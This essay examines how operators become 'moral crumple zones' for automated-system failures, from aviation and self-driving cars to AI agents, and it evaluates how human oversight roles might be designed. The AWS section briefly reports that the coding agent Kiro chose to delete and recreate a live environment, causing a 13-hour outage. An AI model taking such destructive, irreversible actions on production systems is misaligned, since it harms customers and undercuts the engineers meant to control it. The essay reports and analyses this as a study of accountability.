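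Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A wire story about the nuclear regulator's report opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. Kemeny's commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish reads this as a contrast between failing humans and working equipment, though she notes that the commission also found systemic problems. The commission said its criticism of people also covered the organisations that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants, so its remark about "human failures" is less critical of the operators than it seems on its own.

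The plant's managers were seriously at fault. They had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to cut corners on valve tests to save time and money.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, and a synthetic voice announced a stall. Pilots learn to recover by pushing the nose down, but he kept pulling it up. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

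Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but the cockpit's signals were misleading. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The control sticks gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, so for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

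Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where they monitored the systems more than they flew by hand. In the emergency, they had to take over with skills they had little chance to practise because of the automation. Bainbridge had warned that operators would face this problem.

Elish points out that, for certification, regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. By this standard, an autopilot that hands a plane to a startled crew in a storm has worked correctly, and only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

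French investigators concluded in 2012 that the frozen sensors had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also cited training and feedback from the aircraft's systems. According to Elish, American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN explained only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

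In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash because it found too little evidence of a direct link between their decisions and the crash, according to Millennium Post's *Airbus and Air France face verdict over 2009 Rio-Paris crash*. The prosecutors had argued for acquittal but later appealed. On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

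Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000, which Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of each company's revenue. Both said they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

Taken literally, the court's phrase is close to the opposite of a crumple zone, because it leaves the pilots who held the plane in a stall with no responsibility. A French pilots' union objected only to placing responsibility "solely on the pilots".

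### Turning the metaphor into a test

"Moral crumple zone" is a memorable phrase, and people could apply it to almost any accident in which an operator gets blamed. Three conditions make it more demanding:

- Limited control: a competent person with the operator's information, time and authority would have had little chance of preventing the harm.
- Disproportionate blame: the operator's share of the blame is clearly larger than their share of the control.
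- Escape: a firm or a technology that had more influence over the outcome gets less blame as a result.

Without the condition about escape, the test would include cases in which the public is merely harsh. Suppose the bank fires the loan officer, but also compensates the carpenter, repairs the software and fires the executive who bought it. The bank may have been unfair to the officer, but nobody escaped responsibility by blaming her.

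Whether a case fits the test can change over time. The Air France pilots fit it fairly well in 2012 press coverage but badly in the 2026 judgment. Elish would expect something like this, because she thinks crumple zones form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident. At Three Mile Island, it is doubtful that the technology escaped blame. Elish writes that the accident profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, which is hard to reconcile with the technology having come out of it looking sound.

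She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. When a technician typed commands quickly in a particular incorrect order, a software error made the machine release radiation while the screen showed that it had delivered none. Technicians then repeated the dose. Patients' complaints of pain were their only sign that anything was wrong. Injured patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

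Among Elish's cases, the Therac-25 comes closest to a failure that operators could not have prevented, and its operators largely escaped blame. So operators may be most likely to be blamed when they had enough control for observers to imagine them stopping the accident, but little chance of using it well. This would fit the idea from the blame experiments that people judge by how easily they can imagine the harm being avoided. Elish offers another explanation for why the Therac-25 operators escaped blame, which is that the overdoses became public almost two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

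### The safety driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down until just before the impact. Elish recounts that within days, the local police chief did not rule out charges against the driver but said that Uber was probably not at fault.

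The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found serious faults in the car. According to its 2019 final report, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, for example as a vehicle and then a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms. They had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which, according to reporting that Elish cites, would probably have stopped the car in time.

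The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the video that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention.

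In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber escaped prosecution, although it settled with members of Herzberg's family and the NTSB criticised it publicly. It's harder to say whether Vasquez had limited control. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, so she could probably have prevented it. But Uber decided how many people would be in each car, how long they would have to watch a system that seldom required them to act, and whether anyone would notice if they stopped watching. If a company employs enough drivers in those conditions, some of them will look away. Uber therefore had far more control than Vasquez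 over how likely such a crash was, even if she may have had more control over what happened that night.

### A jury divides the fault

Tesla has also asked its drivers to supervise. Elish notes that in 2015 the company proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal, which would have made the driver an approver.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo.

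In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury put the compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

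The plaintiffs in the case against Tesla argued that the company should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" as misleading.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla reply that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee's use of the accelerator is a good reason to assign most of the fault to McGee. The comparison with other cars is a weaker argument against Tesla's share of the fault, because an entire industry can give drivers too little help to stay attentive.

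McGee does not fit the description of a moral crumple zone well, because he could have left the phone on the floor and Tesla has not escaped blame. Like Vasquez, he looked away from the road when he was supposed to be supervising a machine, but the law treated the two companies very differently. This is partly because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, whereas a prosecutor has to decide separately whether each party committed a crime.

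The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In September the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on November 9, when Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

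### "User error" at Amazon

AI coding agents have led to similar arguments, so far with much lower stakes. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

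Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool. It also says that the outage affected only one service, for tracking cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions.

"User error" could mean that an engineer approved Kiro's action without thinking, or that someone had earlier given the role too many permissions. In the second case, the engineer who used Kiro that day might have had little reason to expect trouble. AWS says that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise (PYMNTS, *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*). But the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions and could make changes without a second person's review (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate"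 a customer-facing system*).

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That is a sensible remedy if the problem was that one person's mistake could take down a service, and it suggests that "user error" is an incomplete explanation. Blaming user error also protects a product that Amazon sells by subscription and was pressing its own staff to use. Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. But Amazon's public account doesn't name an engineer, so there's no sign that any individual took a disproportionate share of the blame.

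In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that left customers unable to check out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

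Here the AI only advised. The engineer made a commission error if there was evidence at hand that the advice was wrong, but Amazon hasn't said whether there was. In a separate statement, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", even though the mistake began with an AI tool's advice. Amazon accepts some responsibility, saying that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

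Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements. Under such a rule, each of these changes would have a named approver who could be blamed if it went wrong. Whether that person deserved the blame would depend on whether they had enough time and knowledge of the change to catch the mistake.

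### Blaming the chatbot

A company can also try to shift responsibility to its machine. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this after the customer had travelled, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

In 2024, Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

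Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. If this defence had succeeded, Moffatt would have been a fairly clear example of a moral crumple zone, a customer paying for an error that the airline was much better placed to prevent.

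### Gaps and crumple zones

If the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was responsible for itself, nobody would have had to answer for the error. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more general version of this problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour to some extent. The maker of an ordinary machine usually can, and so can an operator who follows the manual. But when a machine learns from experience, neither of them may be able to predict what it will do. In that case neither is responsible, and the machine itself can't be. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

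Matthias is too quick to infer a lack of responsibility from unpredictable behaviour. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but knows enough to keep it on a leash. Uber couldn't have predicted that Herzberg would cross that road that night, but it knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Matthias's argument is stronger for harms of a kind that no one could reasonably have anticipated.

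In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that new technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks of responsibility as a flexible set of practices in which we ask people to explain themselves, judge what their actions reveal about them, and sanction or correct them. After a machine causes harm, we can still demand answers from the people who built or deployed it, and we can correct or restrict the machine, so we can nearly always respond in some way. But a victim's family may want to know who deserves blame, and correcting a machine doesn't answer that.

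A responsibility gap and a crumple zone can look the same to the carpenter, who may be told only that something went wrong. If the AI ignored his hospital bill because of a quirk that no one at the bank or the software company could have foreseen, there may be a gap, because nobody can fairly be blamed. If the bank's data team had known about the problem for a year and the bank then disciplined the loan officer, there is a crumple zone, because the bank blamed the wrong person.

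The two can also occur together, since Elish describes operators as filling gaps in accountability. But her cases mostly involve people who could have foreseen the failure. The Air France crash was hardly unforeseeable, since an Associated Press investigation found that Airbus had known about problems with that type of sensor since at least 2002. A company that claims there is a responsibility gap may have failed to look for the problem.

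### Were the cases chosen because they fit?

Elish picked famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so we can't use them to estimate how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. Even among the cases here, none clearly meets all the conditions of the test.

| Case | Did the operator have little control? | Was the blame disproportionate? | Did the firm or technology escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
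| Three Mile Island | Partly | In early press coverage | No |
| Air France 447, press in 2012 | Partly | Probably | To a large extent |
| Air France 447, judgment of 2026 | Partly | No | No, pending further appeals |
| Therac-25 | Yes | No | No |
| Uber in Tempe | Partly | Arguably | From prosecution |
| Tesla in Key Largo | No | No | No, pending appeal |
| Kiro outage at AWS | Unclear | No individual named | In Amazon's account |

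The concept of a moral crumple zone would cover almost any collision if it applied whenever a driver might have misunderstood the other car. In one of Elish's examples, other drivers often ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars, and Google attributed nearly all of the cars' accidents to humans. Elish suggests that the test cars may have confused those drivers by being unusually cautious or slow, which would make the drivers a moral crumple zone. But she also says that such collisions may simply be common in stop-and-go traffic.

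She does have some broader evidence. Historians of aviation have found that "pilot error" long served as a catch-all explanation for crashes, and American courts have consistently upheld the rule that the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft. A proper test would take every accident of one kind over several years and have experts judge how much control the operator had, without telling them whom the press or the courts blamed. Researchers could then see whether operators with little control received a disproportionate share of the blame.

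Accident records are also biased against operators. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 dangerous errors and its operators catch 990. The other ten cause accidents, and in each one an investigator will find an operator who failed to step in. Human error will seem to be involved in every accident, even though the operators caught 99% of the machine's errors. This doesn't excuse any particular operator, but it means that finding a human mistake in every accident is weak evidence of how good the operators were.

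Some operators were still negligent. Elish accepts that the Three Mile Island operators made the accident worse, and she defends the Air France pilots by arguing that their training and cockpit made failure likely. Vasquez and McGee have less of an excuse, because looking away from the road is dangerous however well the car is designed.

A negligent operator can still be a moral crumple zone, because the test concerns shares of blame. If Vasquez deserved half of the blame for Herzberg's death and received nearly all of it, Uber escaped most of its share. But it is hard to decide what share she deserved. The Florida jury had to choose a share for McGee, and another jury could reasonably have chosen a different one.

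## How can a role match responsibility to control?

Juries and investigators have to work out after an accident how much control an operator had. An employer can deal with much of this in advance, by designing jobs in which people answer only for what they can influence. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what such a job requires. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

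- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

On this view, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also means well.

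### Where the approving officer falls short

Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", which only appear to make a difference, as causal power. The loan officer who denied the carpenter's loan after ten seconds seems to have causal power, because she could have stopped the letter by refusing it. But if the bank's software returns every refused letter to the same AI, which drafts it again, refusing is a pseudo-option. If refusing means an hour of paperwork, it is a real option but an unattractive one.

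She fails the second condition most clearly, since she knew the AI's answer and almost nothing else. Taken literally, though, the definition would excuse an officer who had a free hour and chose not to open the file, because she lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires. A fairer test would be whether she could reasonably have obtained that knowledge.

Self-control depends partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone whose job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Even a conscientious officer with several hundred near-identical approvals a day is in a similar position.

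An overseer's good intentions may conflict with her other duties. An HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking may find that correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files she clears has a similar conflict. Managers can't make people have good intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make such intentions more likely.

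The four conditions are better for finding faults in a role than for predicting how well it will work. If someone can prevent a harm, knows how, is able to act and wants to, they will nearly always prevent it, so a role that meets all four conditions succeeds almost by definition. The hard part is making sure a real officer meets each condition well enough.

### Five remedies

Researchers and practitioners have proposed many changes to roles to match people's responsibility to their control, but there is direct evidence for only a few that they make people check an AI's work better.

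| Remedy | Condition it mainly supports | Evidence on checking |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each AI system | Causal power | Proposal only |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Epistemic access | Related research on over-reliance |
| Giving reasons before approving | Epistemic access | Proposal, with mixed results from related experiments |
| Fewer but weightier approvals | Self-control | Proposal only |
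| Planted errors with feedback | Self-control | Related experiments on seeing a machine fail |

An AI workflow must have a named owner who can change or suspend it. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." Donna Wilczek of Basware adds that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". At the bank, the owner would answer for how many files each officer gets and whether the software can take account of a hospital bill, while the officer would answer for the decisions she could really make.

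Naming an owner would at least settle the question that divided the business leaders in the Wharton survey, but it doesn't give that person power. If the owner can't suspend the system, the blame just moves to someone more senior. Amazon's reported sign-off rule names approvers for changes but doesn't name an owner for the tool.

The officer could record her own decision before seeing the AI's, which would prevent its answer from influencing how she reads the file. Sterz and colleagues cite research by Zana Buçinca and others in which making people think about a case for some time before a final decision seemed to partly counter this anchoring, though people also liked the system less. Making someone wait isn't quite the same as making her commit to an answer, so the research supports the general idea of thinking first more than this specific remedy.

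Recording the officer's first judgement also lets the bank see how often she switches to the AI's answer, which an approval rate can't show. If she and the AI are each right on about 90% of files and make independent errors, they should agree on 82%. If her final decisions match the AI's on 99%, she must have switched to the AI's answer on at least 17% of files. Since the two are equally accurate, the AI is wrong in about half of their initial disagreements, so the bank could send all the files they disagreed on to a second officer.

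The drawback is that she has to work through every file herself, so the bank saves little time by using the AI. She might also enter a hasty guess just to see the AI's answer.

**Giving reasons.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes "reasoning probes", short questions that appear at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An officer reviewing the carpenter's loan denial might answer that his past bankruptcy makes a default likely, which could prompt the officer to ask what caused the bankruptcy.

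The position paper doesn't test the probes, and the closest experiments had mixed results. Students who had to justify performance ratings in writing rated people more accurately, but people choosing job applicants did not detectably check more when they expected questions about their reasoning. An officer could also copy the AI's explanation into the box.

Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may stop overriding it when they think they can't explain the decision well. A bank that wants an officer's reasons should therefore ask for them whether the officer agrees or disagrees with the system.

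*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that people can't approve every action in an AI agent's long chain of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. They hope this will reduce "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

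The earlier example, in which a $20 check caught 80% of errors that cost $4,000 each, shows why this might help. Suppose the AI is wrong about 1% of 200 files, and the bank can select 40 that contain 70% of the errors.

| | Officer checks all 200 | Officer checks the selected 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $4,000 | $800 |
| Errors caught, on average | 1.6 | 1.12 |
| Losses prevented | $6,400 | $4,480 |
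| Net gain | $2,400 | $3,680 |

Checking fewer files is better for the bank here, even though it catches fewer errors. Each check is also worth more to the officer. Errors now make up 3.5% of the files she sees, so a check is worth $112 to her if she feels fully responsible, and it is still worth its cost if she feels only 18% responsible. When the files weren't selected, she had to feel at least 62.5% responsible for a check to be worth its cost.

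All of this depends on which files the bank sends the officer. If she gets only the ones the AI is unsure about, she may never see the carpenter's, because an AI that gives no weight to hospital bills could be confident about denying him. The bank could instead send her every denial that involves a bankruptcy, plus a random sample of the rest.

The Singapore document also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 1%, the bank would have to check about 300 files in a row properly and find no errors.

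**Planted errors.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. They cite research on airport baggage screening, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. At the bank, a supervisor could slip in a fictitious application with an obviously bad recommendation and tell the officer afterwards whether she caught it.

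Planting errors gives the bank a direct way to distinguish checking from rubber-stamping. Hvizdalova suggests treating a 99% approval rate as a probable sign of rubber-stamping, but an officer who checked perfectly would also have that rate if the AI were very good. If the bank plants 50 errors and an officer catches 10, it learns much more about how well she checks than it would from her approval rate.

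Some evidence suggests that the feedback would help too. The Berlin students accepted fewer wrong diagnoses after seeing the aid fail once, and programmers fixed more hidden defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. Neither experiment tested planted errors over months of ordinary work, when officers might learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that this is workplace surveillance and a bank could reuse the results in performance reviews. An officer who expected that might concentrate on spotting the tests.

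### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
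- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary of its second paragraph, the people who oversee a system need competence, training, authority and support. If the carpenter's bank were in the EU, its software supplier would have to make it possible for the officer to override the AI, and the bank would have to give her the authority to do so.

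Sterz and colleagues find that the law covers causal power, epistemic access and, to some extent, self-control, but has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions. They also criticise Article 14 for mixing a concrete demand for something like a stop button with a vague one for proper understanding. The article's list doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs, which the officer needed in order to notice that the hospital bill had no effect. It also doesn't mention having enough time.

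They consider the item on automation bias out of place because it singles out one psychological problem among many. But the item has some experimental support. In Skitka's flight experiment, a similar warning reduced commission errors, though not omission errors.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the delay covers most of the obligations in the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains both articles.

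### When a credit score is a decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already treats advising and deciding differently. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This clearly covers an AI that refuses loans by itself, but a company whose software only produces a score for a lender could argue that it merely advises.

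SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took roughly this position. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but wouldn't disclose the factors it used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It said its business partners made the actual decisions. The regulator rejected her complaint, and she took the matter to a German court, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

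In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that an inadequate score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The difficult question was whether a score could be a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it was undisputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers and that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

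The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ the information that people can demand about automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't provide that information because it didn't have it. The American loan officers in Lee and colleagues' interviews had much the same problem, because they had to explain refusals without being able to see how they were reached.

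The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. Automated decisions remain lawful when they are necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the CJEU gave more weight to the score's real authority than to the bank's formal authority. This makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of an automated process. But "in almost all cases", like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the bank's officers investigated the low scores. The court didn't specify how often a lender must depart from the score, or how carefully it must check, before the score stops being a decision.

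It also concerned an outside agency. If the bank instead runs its own AI and an officer approves the letters, the worry about companies evading the law still applies, but the information gap is smaller because the bank has both the score and the means to explain it. A court would still have to decide whether ten seconds of human attention keeps the decision from being "solely" automated.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

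The policy researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence indicates that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore promise a safeguard that doesn't work, which makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

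At the bank, an executive could answer every doubt about the AI by pointing out that an officer approves each letter, and could then blame that officer when the carpenter complained. The oversight rule would have helped to create a moral crumple zone by making the system look safe while leaving her to take the blame.

Green proposed relying on institutional oversight instead. As Sterz and colleagues describe this approach, anyone who wants to require human oversight of a system must first have evidence that people can provide it. The concern is still current, since Tech Policy Press reported in May 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

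Sterz and colleagues reply that we shouldn't dismiss oversight before we understand what makes it effective. They cite studies in which operators did catch machines' errors. In the second Berlin experiment, 77 of 88 students also rejected the wrong diagnosis. Those students had readable gauges, the power to reject the diagnosis and a warning that the aid could be wrong. If people succeed in such conditions and fail in others, a failure may be a reason to redesign the job rather than to give up on human reviewers.

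This is a good answer to the claim that people can't oversee machines, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. A bank that says its officers are an effective safeguard should be able to show that they catch bad recommendations, for instance by testing them with planted errors. The claim that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable is harder to assess, because we would need to know which systems agencies would have abandoned without the promise of a human reviewer.

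### Better decisions that nobody made

Even in a well-designed role, a person advised by an AI may make worse decisions than the AI would alone. Suppose a bank gets 4% of decisions wrong when officers decide with an AI's advice, and 3% wrong when the AI decides alone. Over 10,000 applications, removing the officers would reduce the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 300, but no human would have considered those 300 cases.

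Faas and colleagues found that the only option that made their drone overseers more accurate also made them feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for safety-critical work. They ask whether anyone should require people to be there if those people don't improve accuracy and can't fairly be held responsible for the result.

In a technique called conformal prediction, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on its own if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they could choose only from the set. With this technique, the officer would no longer approve finished decisions and would see only the files that required her to choose between answers.

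However, a loan application has only two possible answers, approve or deny. If the set leaves out the right one, the officer isn't given a choice between them, so at a 95% setting up to about 5% of all files could be decided wrongly without reaching her. Her role would be fair, but the worst mistakes would be in files she never sees.

Someone else can answer for those. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be responsible for the same risk. An executive who chose the system, knew its error rate and could have suspended it meets their conditions for responsibility better than an officer with ten seconds. The executive can reasonably be asked why the bank accepted a 3% error rate and whether it tried to find out whom the errors were affecting.

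The executive still can't tell the carpenter why the bank turned him down. To find out, the carpenter needs to be able to appeal to an officer who has his file, enough time and the power to reverse the decision. Appeals are also a fairly good way to choose which files a person should review, because the applicant often knows something the AI missed. But they protect only people who realise that something has gone wrong and have the energy to pursue it.

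An appeal also works only if the bank can still undo its decision. The bank can lend the carpenter the money a month late, although he may have lost the contract by then. Nobody can undo a car crash, so if a self-driving system has fewer crashes without a human supervisor, its maker has to choose between preventing more crashes and keeping a driver who could answer for some of them. A maker that removes the driver for safety should expect to answer for the crashes that remain, because there is no longer a driver for the public to blame.
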